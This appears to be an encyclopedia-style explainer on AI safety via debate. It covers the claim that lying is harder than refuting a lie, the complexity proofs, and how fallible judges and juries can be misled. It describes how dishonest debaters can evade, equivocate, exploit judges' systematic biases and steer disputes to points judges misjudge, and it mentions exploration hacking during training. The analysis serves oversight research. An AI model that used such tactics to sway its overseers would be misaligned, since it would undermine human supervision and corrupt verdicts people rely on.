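# The premise that truth is easier to defend than falsehood in AI safety via debate

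## What the premise claims, and four versions of it

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two AI systems argue over a question, a human judge decides which one won, and training rewards the winner. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, introduced it in 2018. The method rests on the premise that, in such a contest, lying is harder than refuting a lie. People often restate this as "truth is easier to defend than falsehood", which is a different claim.

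### Why two systems might help where one does not

Developers commonly have people rate a language model's outputs, then train the model to produce outputs that rate well. This works as long as the raters can tell good work from bad. In *Writeup*, an account of research at OpenAI in late 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compare this kind of training to hiring a physicist and paying them according to how good their answers look to a layperson. The physicist then has a reason to give lazy or wrong answers that sound right. An AI system with superhuman knowledge of physics would have the same reason if its reward came from lay ratings. Researchers call the search for a solution to this problem scalable oversight.

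In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) reach their proposal by going through tasks in order of difficulty. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a photograph. A person cannot perform others but can judge them on sight, such as a simulated robot's backflip. In harder tasks, an answer may have a flaw too subtle for the supervisor to notice. A second system could point out the flaw, but its criticism might also be mistaken, and then somebody has to point out that mistake. Debate is the natural limit of this process, in which two systems attack each other's claims until what is left is small enough for a person to decide.

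*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives a more practical example. An AI system drafts a legal contract of several thousand pages, which expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify. A rival system that looks for flaws need only quote a few lines, and a person can quickly judge whether those lines defeat the purpose of the contract. The hope is that a person can recognise the flaw even if finding it takes superhuman skill.

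### The debate game

The 2018 version of the game has five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer, and the two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won.
5. The game is zero-sum: one debater wins exactly what the other loses, so each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

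The judge follows an instruction such as "pick the debater who said the most useful true thing." The judge can either name a winner or give one debater a score *a* between −1 and 1, in which case the other gets −*a*. Both debaters can be copies of one model, which keeps them evenly matched. After training, the model can give its answer and stop at step 2, without a debate.

Debate gives the two debaters opposed rewards so that each has a reason to expose the other's lies. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters whenever both were honest, but nobody has a definition of honesty to apply in advance, so debaters who could win rewards together might agree on a consistent set of lies.

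"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bob is ahead at first because Bali sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, which puts Alaska ahead. Bob answers that expedited passport service takes only two weeks, which puts Bali back in front. The exchange continues until one debater sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind, and resigns. The judge feeling certain is not a reason to stop, because a judge who had forgotten about passports might have felt certain of Bali after the opening answers and of Alaska one statement later.

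The debate leaves out much that someone planning a real holiday would want to hear, such as Bali's nicer beaches, Alaska's pleasant summers and the merits of Hawaii. But a debater who changes the subject loses. If Alice had answered the case for Bali by proposing Hawaii, Bob should have won, because Bali was already a sufficient reply to Alaska. Each debater picks the line of argument it expects to hold up, so when both debaters are strong, the outcome of one line is evidence about all the lines they didn't pursue. Irving and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version of the game, this lets a limited judge settle questions whose full argument is exponentially larger than anything the judge reads. The holiday is an easy example, since every objection fits into a sentence and the judge can understand each one.

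### The central claim and the hopes built on it

Irving and colleagues state the claim on which debate's usefulness depends: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They add that whether it holds in a particular setting is an empirical question. Later they tie the claim to a human judge, which matters because the claim might hold for two debaters in front of a physicist but not for the same two in front of a layperson.

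If the claim is true, they write, "we can hope for" three more things:

- In every Nash equilibrium of the game, meaning every pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone, both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can, and look for details or counterarguments that the other missed.
- Some version of gradient descent, the usual procedure for adjusting a model in small steps, can find approximate equilibria of this kind, and training stays stable around them.
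- At equilibrium the debaters are about as capable as AI systems that developers train with no safety measures at all.

None of these hopes follows from the central claim by logic alone, and "AI safety via debate" does not claim that any of them does. The hope about capability differs from the other two because it concerns whether anyone would use the method. A developer has little incentive to adopt a training scheme that produces a much weaker system.

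### Lying, refuting and defending

"Harder to lie than to refute a lie" compares one debater's task of making a false statement with the other's task of showing that it is false. "Truth is easier to defend than falsehood" compares the whole case for the true answer with the whole case for a false one. The two comparisons can give different results when a debater can defend a false answer without making any particular false statement.

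Kovařík and Carey (2019) describe such a case in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* In their simplified model, feature debate, the world is a long list of facts. The debaters take turns revealing facts, and the judge can check any one of them. Suppose the question is whether the first *K* facts all hold, and they do. The honest debater must reveal all *K* to prove it, while the opponent, who answers "no", only has to avoid revealing any of them.

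When *K* = 10, each debater has five turns, and the judge initially gives each fact even odds, the false answer can win. The honest debater reveals five of the ten facts while the opponent talks about irrelevant ones. The judge then puts the chance that the other five all hold at (1/2)⁵, or about 3%, and sides with the false answer. In this game, defending the truth takes ten steps and defending the falsehood takes none, but refuting an outright lie takes only one. If the opponent had said that fact seven did not hold, a single check would have exposed the lie.

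This result depends on two assumptions, and a designer could change either. First, the model's judge doesn't consider that the debaters choose what to reveal. A shrewder judge would reason that an opponent who knew of a failed fact would have shown it. Second, the rules let the opponent say "no" without saying which fact fails. If the opponent had to name one, the evasion would become a lie that the honest debater could refute in one step. Kovařík and Carey think such commitments are probably critical to debate's success. So the 2018 claim supports the popular restatement only if the rules make a false answer depend, somewhere, on a specific false statement. Shah and colleagues give a version of the requirement that also covers evasion, which is that avoiding getting caught in a lie must be harder than refuting one. They write that whether this holds is a major focus of current work.

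Debaters in the 2018 game don't have to lie, because they choose their answers. Experimenters usually assign the sides instead, so that they can see whether honesty wins, and they call the debater with the true answer honest and the one with the false answer dishonest. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, object that lying also requires disbelieving what one says. They argue that a debater who sincerely believed the wrong answer could defend it as effectively as its opponent defends the right one, which would undermine the premise. The objection is fair, but the labels "honest debater" and "dishonest debater" are still useful as long as they refer only to the answer a debater defends.

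### Four claims under one name

Somebody who appeals to the premise may have any of four claims in mind.

- The listener claim is about a single speaker: people are moved less by a false case than by a true one. Speakers of equal skill who, with nobody answering them, shifted people as far toward falsehoods as toward truths would refute it.
- The contest claim brings in an opponent: a judge who hears equally able debaters on both sides will favour the true answer. Judges who picked the false answer at least as often as the true one, over a fair range of questions, would refute it.
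- The winning-strategy claim is about the best possible play: the honest debater has a strategy that beats every dishonest one and, in a stronger form of the claim, can compute it at a cost comparable to the opponent's. One dishonest strategy that no honest play can beat would refute it, and one that honest play can beat only at vastly greater cost would refute the stronger form.
- The training claim is about what developers end up with: models trained to win debates come to give true answers. Models that went on getting better at winning while their answers got no truer would refute it.

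These claims are easy to confuse. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) explain the 2018 sentence as meaning that the most successful debating strategies should lead judges to good decisions, not trick them, confuse them or prolong the debate indefinitely. That reading is close to the winning-strategy claim. Their experiment, however, measures how often judges choose correctly after hearing two capable people argue, which bears on the contest claim. In their comparison condition, consultancy, one expert argues for an assigned answer, which is correct half the time, while the judge asks questions. This is closer to the situation in the listener claim, although a judge who can question the speaker is better placed than one who can only listen.

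*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes the versions more carefully. It describes theoretical work that seeks protocols in which the honest debater needs only a feasible amount of computation and the dishonest one gains nothing from using exponentially more. This is the stronger form of the winning-strategy claim. The paper calls its own question, whether debate gives a weaker judge a more accurate signal about correctness, "a narrower prerequisite".

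All four versions concern which answer wins. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that even when the verdict is correct, the debaters are free to choose which true things to mention, how to frame them and in what order. A debater could use that freedom to influence the judge's beliefs about other matters, even if every version of the premise held.

### Why one version does not guarantee the next

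Suppose that a bridge is safe, for reasons that take ten steps to explain. Speaking alone, an engineer who explains them convinces most of an audience, and a crank who declares the bridge unsafe convinces few, as the listener claim predicts. Suppose the two then debate, with five turns each. The crank asks one-sentence questions about one step at a time, and each question takes the engineer two turns to answer. The turns run out with several doubts still open, and a judge who goes by open doubts decides against the bridge. So the listener claim can hold for a pair of cases even when the false side wins the debate. Kovařík and Carey build a similar effect into feature debate, where a dishonest debater can reveal one true but misleading fact that the honest debater needs several rounds to explain away. Conversely, a falsehood may persuade people very well until somebody answers it, and debate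 relies on this being common.

The contest claim does not imply the winning-strategy claim, because the honest debater can win on average and still be certain to lose in some cases. When each debater has *N* turns, feature debate finds the truth on any question that depends on at most *N* facts, since the honest debater can reveal them all. On questions that depend on *N* + 1 facts, the error can be as large as the scale allows. If nine questions in ten fall within the limit, judges will side with the truth at least nine times in ten, and the contest claim will appear to hold, even though the honest debater may have no winning strategy on some of the remaining questions. Similarly, a high success rate against the dishonest debaters tested is weak evidence that the honest debater can beat a trick none of them tried, and training a model to win amounts to a search for such tricks.

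The existence of a winning strategy also doesn't mean that training will find it. In any finite game with no chance, no hidden information and no draws, one side has a winning strategy from the first move. In a game as large as Go, that fact doesn't help even programs that beat every human player to find the strategy. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) therefore requires separately that honest play is the equilibrium, that this remains true for debaters with realistic limits on computation, and that training has come close to the equilibrium. The last requirement could fail through exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying arguments that would earn a high reward, so training never reinforces them. Training can also be slow. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a critic model that had the true verdict from the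 start still learned only slowly to convince the judge of it.

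## How a short debate can settle a very long argument

Irving and colleagues support the debate proposal with a proof from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. The proof concerns the weaker form of the winning-strategy claim, that a winning strategy for the true answer exists, however much computation it requires. To make a proof possible, they replace the human judge with a computer program, *H*. *H* reads a question and the debaters' statements about it, then outputs 1 for yes or 0 for no.

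### From P to PSPACE

*H* has to be fast, meaning that it runs in polynomial time. Its number of steps can grow no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input, such as *n*² or *n*³. For an input of length 100, *n*³ is a million steps, which a computer finishes in an instant. A program that takes 2ⁿ steps would need about 10³⁰ for the same input, which is too many to run in practice.

Suppose a school is arranging its timetable. *H* can check a finished timetable for clashes by going through the lessons one by one. This problem is in P, the class of problems that a polynomial-time program can solve alone.

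It is harder to decide whether any clash-free timetable exists, because there are too many candidates to try. But *H* can check a good candidate if somebody presents one. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a proof that a polynomial-time program can check. One debater is enough here. Alice, who wants *H* to say yes, finds a clash-free timetable and presents it.

Nobody has proved that NP is larger than P, but most experts expect that it is. If the two classes were equal, *H* could do Alice's work itself. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence that they differ at 96% the day after AI systems proved an algebraic counterpart of the conjecture.

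Now suppose the school wants a timetable that leaves every class with a teacher whichever ten of its hundred teachers fall ill. Alice can propose one, but *H* can't check it against all of the about 17 trillion possible groups of ten. Instead, Bob, who wants *H* to say no, names one group, and *H* checks only that group. If a timetable that meets the requirement exists, Alice can propose it and Bob has no good reply. If none exists, then whatever timetable Alice proposes, Bob can name a group that defeats it. Under perfect play, the debate therefore settles whether *there is* a timetable *x* such that, *for all* groups *y*, *H* accepts. This is written ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*), where *q* is the question.

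If the school lets Alice rearrange a few lessons after the teachers fall ill, she gets a third turn and the formula gets another "there is". Each of Alice's turns adds a "there is", and each of Bob's adds a "for all".

| Turns | What perfect play settles | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | *H*(*q*) | P |
| 1 | ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*) | NP |
| 2 | ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) | Σ₂P |
| A fixed number *n* | ∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, …) | ΣₙP |
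| A number that grows polynomially with the length of *q* | ∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, …) | PSPACE |

The classes with a fixed number of turns form the polynomial hierarchy. PSPACE contains all of them. It is usually defined without games, as the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. That can be very long, because a machine with only 100 bits of memory can pass through 2¹⁰⁰ states before it repeats one.

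Irving and colleagues match the first row to tasks people can demonstrate and the second to tasks they can only judge. The rows below correspond to debate.

### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 1 of the 2018 paper states that for any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a polynomial-time judge so that optimal play in a debate with polynomially many steps solves the problem. The proof takes only two sentences because it relies on the textbook theorem that every PSPACE problem can be written in the form in the last row of the table, with a suitable *H* and number of turns. Alice then makes the "there is" choices and Bob makes the "for all" choices.

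The debater who is right can force a win. If the formula is true, Alice has a first move that keeps it true whatever Bob replies, then a second such move, and so on until *H* outputs 1. If the formula is false, Bob can answer each of Alice's moves with one that keeps it false, until *H* outputs 0.

The textbook theorem is less obvious. Take a program with *m* bits of memory that runs for up to 2ᵐ steps, and suppose Alice claims that it ends by printing "yes". A record of the run would be too long for anyone to read, but Alice can write down the contents of the memory at the halfway point, which take up only *m* bits. If her claim about the end is false, then either the first half of the run doesn't lead to her halfway state or the second half doesn't lead from there to "yes". Bob picks the half he says is wrong, and Alice gives the contents of the memory at the midpoint of that half. After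 *m* rounds they disagree about a single step, which *H* can check.

Debate in this form also can't go beyond PSPACE, because a machine can work out who wins by trying every line of play in turn, with only enough memory for about one transcript at a time. Therefore, DEBATE = PSPACE. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) traces the underlying idea to work on "alternating" Turing machines that Chandra and colleagues published in 1981.

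### Counting the primes up to 64

Irving and colleagues illustrate the method with a debate about how many prime numbers there are up to some limit. There are 18 primes up to 64. Suppose Alice claims there are 19. She must say how many lie in each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to 19. Bob then picks the half whose count he says is wrong, and Alice must split that half in the same way.

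| Round | Range in dispute | Alice's claim | Her split | True split | Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–64 | 19 | 11 + 8 | 11 + 7 | 33–64 |
| 2 | 33–64 | 8 | 4 + 4 | 4 + 3 | 49–64 |
| 3 | 49–64 | 4 | 2 + 2 | 1 + 2 | 49–56 |
| 4 | 49–56 | 2 | 1 + 1 | 0 + 1 | 49–52 |
| 5 | 49–52 | 1 | 0 + 1 | 0 + 0 | 51–52 |
| 6 | 51–52 | 1 | 1 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 51 |

After six halvings, Alice is committed to the claim that 51 is prime. The judge finds that 51 = 3 × 17 and awards the debate to Bob. The judge has done six additions and tested one number, and never learns how many primes there are between 1 and 32.

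Alice could have split her total of 19 differently. Splitting it into 12 + 7 would have made the first half false, and 5 + 14 would have made both halves false, so Bob could have picked either. The true counts, 11 and 7, add up to 18, so the judge would have noticed if she had given those. If she had claimed 18 at the start, she could have given the true count at every split, and every path Bob could choose would have ended at a number she described correctly.

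The saving grows quickly with the size of the question. Numbers of up to 100 bits give 2¹⁰⁰ candidates, and the debate takes 100 halvings. The best direct counting method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2⁵⁰ steps, or about 10¹⁵.

In feature debate, Kovařík and Carey's simplified model, the honest debater needed ten turns to establish ten facts. In this example, six rounds are enough for 64 numbers because Alice has to make claims that summarise many facts. Her "8" for the upper half commits her to a claim about 32 numbers, and Bob needs to attack only one part of it.

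### Where truth gets its advantage

In the prime debate, truth is easier to defend because two true counts can't add up to a false total. When Alice splits a false count for a range into counts for its two halves, at least one of those must also be false, so she can move the error but can't remove it. A true count can always be split into two true ones.

The proof of Theorem 1 makes this a guaranteed win under two assumptions. The first is that the judge's final check is correct, which holds because the theorem lets a designer choose *H* to fit the problem. If the judge had mistaken 51 for a prime, Alice would have won the debate. The second is that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows which half is false, even among 2¹⁰⁰ numbers. If he had to guess, he could easily miss Alice's error.

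Under these assumptions, whichever debater holds the true answer can win. *H* judges the debate by running a calculation on what the debaters wrote, so the proof neither assumes nor shows anything about persuasion. The theorem therefore doesn't support the listener claim or the contest claim, which are about how people respond to what they hear. It also doesn't cover the training claim, because it assumes perfect play.

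In the theorem, the designer starts with a problem and picks a judge to suit it, whereas a human judge's abilities are fixed before any problem is chosen. Perfect play still settles which side this person would favour after the best possible debate, but the theorem doesn't establish whether that answers the question somebody wanted answered.

Irving and colleagues describe the complexity arguments as "analogies only" and don't expect practical AI systems to solve everything in PSPACE. They infer from the theorem that, at least in principle, supervision need not limit a model's ability. The limits would then be the model's capacity and the developers' skill in training it.

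Even within the mathematics, the halving trick depends on how the parts of an argument combine. It works when they combine by a simple operation such as addition, but Irving and colleagues are unsure whether it gives the right result when a debater has to weigh several kinds of evidence against each other. Randomness causes a different problem. Suppose a simulation tosses a fair coin a thousand times and Alice reports a thousand heads. Any single toss could have come up heads, so Bob can keep halving the run without finding a false step.

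In this case Bob could point to the total, which is extremely unlikely. But Irving and colleagues doubt that every misleading run has such a statistic. Fixing the random numbers in advance as part of the question restores the theorem, because then only one run is correct. But the researchers think real AI systems probably couldn't learn to play that version, especially where small changes early in the run have large effects later.

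### Arguments too large to write down

The midpoint trick also requires each state of the computation to fit into a statement. If a claim depends on something too large to write out, a dishonest debater can describe it vaguely and choose the details later, depending on which part the opponent attacks.

Researchers at OpenAI met a version of this problem in 2019, when they had people debate physics puzzles. In the prime debate, for example, someone who claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four, can say that three lie "between 0 and 5" and two lie "between 5 and 10". They can list 2, 3 and 5 if challenged on the first part, and 5 and 7 if challenged on the second. Each answer is reasonable by itself, but "between" has changed its meaning, which lets the debater count 5 twice and defend the false total.

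Their remedy was cross-examination, in which a debater can question separate copies of the opponent, none of which sees the others' answers. Bob can ask a copy of Alice from before the challenge whether 5 counts as "between 5 and 10". If she says yes, he attacks the claim that the two parts add up to the total, because 5 is in both. If she says no, he attacks the second part, which then contains only 7. If different copies give different answers, he shows the judge the contradiction.

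In the idealised game, cross-examination expands the class of questions debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, where every "yes" has a proof that may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. For instance, a short rule can specify which nodes are linked in a network of 2¹⁰⁰ nodes. One NEXP question is whether the nodes of such a network can be coloured with three colours so that no two linked nodes match. A complete colouring would be too long to write down.

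Suppose that no such colouring exists but Alice says she has one. In an ordinary debate Bob can ask her about a few nodes, and she can usually invent colours that fit her earlier answers. With copies, she has two options:

- All her copies can answer from one fixed colouring. Since every colouring fails somewhere, Bob finds a link whose two ends match and asks one copy about each end.
- Her copies can answer without a fixed colouring. Bob then asks several copies about the same node until two of them disagree.

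Either way, the judge only has to compare two colours. If the network has a valid colouring, an honest Alice works one out beforehand and all her copies keep to it. Bob again needs enormous computing power, this time to predict what Alice's copies will answer. The method also suits software better than people, since nobody can copy a human debater and erase the copies' memory of the conversation so far.

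### Why one debater is not enough

In an interactive proof, a single powerful prover answers questions from a verifier that doesn't trust it, and tries to convince the verifier that a statement is true. A famous theorem from the early 1990s, IP = PSPACE, shows that one prover can do this for every problem in PSPACE. If the theorem applied to human judges, Alice could prove her answers to them without Bob.

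The method turns logic into arithmetic by writing true as 1 and false as 0. Then "*x* and *y*" becomes *x* × *y*, and "*x* or *y*" becomes 1 − (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*). These expressions give the right results for 0 and 1, but the verifier can also put in other numbers. At *x* = 3 and *y* = 5, "*x* and *y*" comes to 15, which has no logical meaning, but such values help the verifier catch lies. A prover who lies about the formula has to defend the wrong polynomial, and two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points. If the verifier picks a point at random from a large enough set, it will almost certainly detect the lie.

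Human judgement has no such polynomial. A lawyer can say whether a contract clause is fair if the landlord gave notice (1) or didn't (0), but not whether it is fair if notice equals 3. Theorists therefore model human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers queries without revealing how it reached the answers. A result relativises if it still holds when everyone in the game can query such an oracle.

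DEBATE = PSPACE relativises, unlike IP = PSPACE. The proof of Theorem 1 doesn't depend on how *H* works internally. The debaters make their choices, *H* runs once at the end, and the proof still holds if *H* consults a person while it runs. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) quotes the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute as holding that an interactive proof result has to relativise to matter for AI safety. On that view, the second debater makes up for the judge's inability to examine the inner workings of human judgement.

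Chen and her co-authors' own results show that this is too strong as a general rule. They accept that a single prover can't cover every case, which Barbara, Chiesa and Guan had already proved. Suppose a contract has a thousand clauses and is acceptable only if every clause is fair. If Alice says they all are, a judge without Bob's help has to ask the lawyer about every clause, because one unfair clause changes the verdict. If there were an unfair clause, Bob would name it, and the judge would have to ask only about that one.

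But for many questions, the result stays the same when a small fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. Chen and colleagues call such computations robust. Spot checks are enough for these, and in one of their protocols the number of queries grows in proportion to 1/ε. They argue that robustness is a natural requirement for human judgement, since people make mistakes and a verdict that one mistaken answer could overturn wouldn't mean much. They also give a single-prover protocol for oracles that are low-degree polynomials, which they suggest using to check claims about a large database.

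That makes competing debaters necessary for some questions and optional for others. The single-prover protocols also avoid assuming that two AI systems have equal abilities and that one of them is truthful, two assumptions of debate that Chen and colleagues consider doubtful. Researchers might find more exceptions by assuming more about how people judge. Li and colleagues write that all earlier theoretical work on debate treats human judgement as a black box, and they prove a lower limit on the resources a debate needs under that assumption.

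### How little the judge has to read

A polynomial-length debate is much shorter than an exponentially long argument, but it may still be too long for a person to follow. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can follow only three consecutive statements at a time. The theorem still holds in this case, provided each statement has polynomial length. Similarly, an amateur can referee a game of Go without understanding the strategy, by checking that each move is legal and counting the score at the end.

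In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) define Debate Query Complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge can inspect, in the question and transcript together, and still decide a debate correctly. They prove that, for questions of *n* bits, the problems whose query complexity grows no faster than log *n* are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE with the addition of a polynomial-length helper text that may differ for each question length.

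In the proof, the debaters do the judge's calculation. Suppose it can be written as a circuit of a million simple logic gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate. If her final result is wrong, at least one gate's output doesn't follow from its inputs, and Bob identifies that gate, which takes 20 bits. The judge reads those 20 bits, the value Alice gave for the gate, and the values of its two inputs, for a total of 23 bits. For a circuit of *s* gates, the total is log₂ *s* + 3.

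Brown-Cohen and colleagues also call this technique cross-examination, although it involves no copies. As in the 2019 version, a debater commits to something large and the judge looks at a tiny part of it.

No protocol can do much better. If a judge reads 19 bits, choosing each one based on the bits already read, there are fewer than 2¹⁹ (about half a million) bits it could ever look at. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit question, some of those bits would never affect the verdict. Letting the judge choose which bits to read at random reduces the number it must read by at most about three.

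Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the number of queries at around 20 for a million-bit input, however complex the problem. That is about the minimum, and their formula allows for more. If the judge's circuit has *n*³ gates, the formula gives about 63 queries. The judge still reads very little, which supports their main point that the judge's reading time need not grow in step with the difficulty of the task.

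A short debate does not reduce the debaters' work. Alice still has to write out a million values, and Bob still has to find the wrong one. The theorem assumes that both have unlimited computing power and that everybody knows the judge's circuit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as open problems what happens when the judge is an opaque system such as a language model, and how questions to a human would change the count. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) had already answered part of the second question for a different protocol. In that protocol, if a person would always answer the same question in the same way, the judge needs to ask them only a fixed number of questions, however long the computation is.

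## The judge must get the last step right

In the prime-counting debate, Bob's win depends on the judge recognising that 51 isn't prime. Single-step verifiability is the general assumption that the judge can correctly decide the last, smallest point on which the debaters still disagree. It must hold wherever a dishonest debater could make the debate end. It holds automatically in the theorem because the designer chooses the judge. With a human judge, it becomes a claim about what people can judge correctly, and the winning-strategy claim depends on it.

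### One wrong verdict can decide a debate

Suppose the judge can correctly tell whether each number is prime, except for 51, which they think is prime. They are right about 63 of the 64 numbers, or 98.4%. Alice claims there are 19 primes and splits her total as before, so her counts are false only for ranges that contain 51. Bob's only options are to follow those false counts down to 51, where the judge sides with Alice, or to challenge a range she counted correctly, where he also loses.

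An honest Alice would do no better. If she truthfully claims 18 primes, Bob can keep picking the range that contains 51 until she has to say that 51 isn't prime, and the judge rules against her.

The proof breaks because it works backwards from the end of the debate. A debater who is right about the final point wins, so a debater who can always steer towards such a point also wins. If the judge gets one final point wrong, the same reasoning carries the error back to the opening claim. With perfect play, the winning answer is then 19, which is how many numbers up to 64 the judge *believes* are prime.

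High average accuracy doesn't prevent this, because the liar chooses where the dispute ends. Take again the contract whose thousand clauses must all be fair, and suppose they are. A judge who has a 1% chance of misjudging each clause will, on average, mistake ten of them for unfair, and Bob needs only one to win. If the errors are independent, the chance that the judge makes none is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000.

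An honest debater can sometimes steer the debate too. Irving and colleagues tested this in 2018 with images of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole image. One committed to the true digit and the other to a false one. They then took turns revealing pixels to a judge, a small neural network that saw nothing else. The judge named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time from six random pixels. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest one won on 88.9% of the images.

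The lies that still succeeded, however, clustered on 8 and 9, whereas the judge's mistakes with random pixels were scattered across the digits. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think the rules probably caused this, because debaters could reveal only pixels that belonged to the digit. An honest debater couldn't point to an empty spot where an 8 would have had a stroke. Changing the rule might fix that weakness, but only after someone has noticed the weakness.

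The result is encouraging for the contest claim, which is about how often the truth wins. The images on which the liar won are evidence against the stricter winning-strategy claim for this judge and these rules.

### Random errors and systematic errors

A natural remedy is to ask more judges. Whether it works depends on how often each judge is right about the particular point in dispute. If the judges decide independently, a majority vote has the following chance of being right:

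| Number of judges | Each is right 60% of the time | Each is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

The errors in the middle column are random and tend to cancel out, but in the right-hand column most people make the same mistake, so a larger jury is more likely to be wrong.

A judge's average accuracy can hide questions on which the judge is usually wrong. Suppose each judge is right 80% of the time on half of all questions and 40% of the time on the other half, for an average of 60%. A majority vote of 101 independent judges will almost always be right on the easier half and almost always wrong on the harder half, so the jury will average about 51%, which is worse than a single judge. A liar who can make every debate end on one of the harder questions will beat this jury 98% of the time.

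In "Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols" (2026), Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata examine judge hacking, which means exploiting the biases of whoever decides the debate. They show that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win. They argue on theoretical grounds that diverse juries could reduce the risk, but that a majority vote will preserve any bias the members share. They also consider it crucial to know how judges do on the worst claims a debater can steer towards, not only on average. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the argument made by Voudouris and his co-authors and tests part of it.

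Carro and colleagues had people and AI models judge debates about scientific developments such as supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules. Human juries did best when each judge's vote was weighted by confidence, which raised accuracy from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. None of the jury methods significantly improved the accuracy of AI juries, and juries of seven did no better than juries of three.

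Letting AI judges discuss the case could make them less accurate. Carro and colleagues instructed the models to hold either a true or a false general belief about the topic, then measured how often judges changed their answers when the rest of the jury outvoted them. In three-judge juries of copies of one model, outvoted judges who were right gave up the correct answer 25.8% of the time, while those who were wrong adopted it only 17.7% of the time. Mixed juries showed the opposite pattern, although the difference between the two kinds of jury was statistically clear only with seven judges.

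This fits the prediction about shared bias. It is weaker evidence that diversity corrects that bias, because the mixed juries combined different models with different assigned personalities, and either could explain the result. The debaters also defended assigned claims, so they couldn't look for the ones a jury was most likely to misjudge. Carro and colleagues note that their results therefore concern average cases, which leaves open how juries perform in the worst case.

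Other research suggests that AI judges often make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 cases in which one AI judge was confidently wrong. The median verdict of three large language models was the same wrong answer in 82 of them. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best three-judge jury of small models beat the best single judge by only 0.06 percentage points.

*SLMJury* also gives a formula for the noise left in a jury's vote. If *K* judges each have an error rate ε, and any two judges' errors have correlation ρ, the variance is ε(1 − ε)[1 + (*K* − 1)ρ]/*K*. With ρ = 0.2, a jury of 101 averages out noise only about as well as five independent judges, and no larger jury can do better than five.

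### Allowing for errors that nobody has located

Developers could try to design a debate that tolerates some systematic human errors without knowing where those errors are. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to show that it is false. Before the debate starts, Bob commits to a rule for which human answers he will overrule. He can change those answers however he likes, as long as the rule covers at most a fraction ε of all questions.

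Suppose Alice says that a bridge is overloaded. If her case rests on one inspector's reading of one gauge, Bob can defeat it by overruling that reading. But if 200 separate readings each show the overload and Bob can overrule only 50, her case still holds. When both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when some argument for her statement would still hold no matter which fraction ε of the answers were wrong.

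The fraction of questions people get wrong depends on which questions are counted. People may be wrong about only one in a thousand of the questions they normally meet, while trained debaters steer almost every dispute to the questions people get wrong. Measuring errors on the questions that debates actually reach would avoid this mismatch, but there is less reason to assume that people rarely err on strange questions that debaters have selected.

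Wei Dai raised two further objections in a comment. The first is that it is unclear how to measure ε for questions with no known answers for comparison. The second is that the answers relevant to any one dispute may be such a tiny fraction of all possible answers that Bob could overrule every one of them, leaving Alice unable to prove anything. Irving replied to the first objection that larger teams with more time and expertise could provide better answers for comparison, or developers could increase ε until the system stops making progress, then reduce it slightly. He acknowledges that the second method sets ε by what developers can manage rather than by what is safe.

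Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, reach a similar requirement for a different set-up, in which one AI system makes a claim and a fallible person checks parts of its argument. They can limit the risk of accepting a false claim only if there is a limit on how often each check passes one. That limit must hold for every strategy the AI might use, so good average accuracy isn't enough.

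More checks make it harder for a false claim to pass, but they also give a true claim more chances to fail. If the AI answers every question adequately and the person carries out each check correctly 95% of the time, a true claim is guaranteed only a 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, chance of passing 20 checks. Debate avoids this build-up of errors because the judge makes only one final check. But the opponent chooses that check, so debate depends on the judge's accuracy on the check they are most likely to get wrong.

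### How people could fail at the last step

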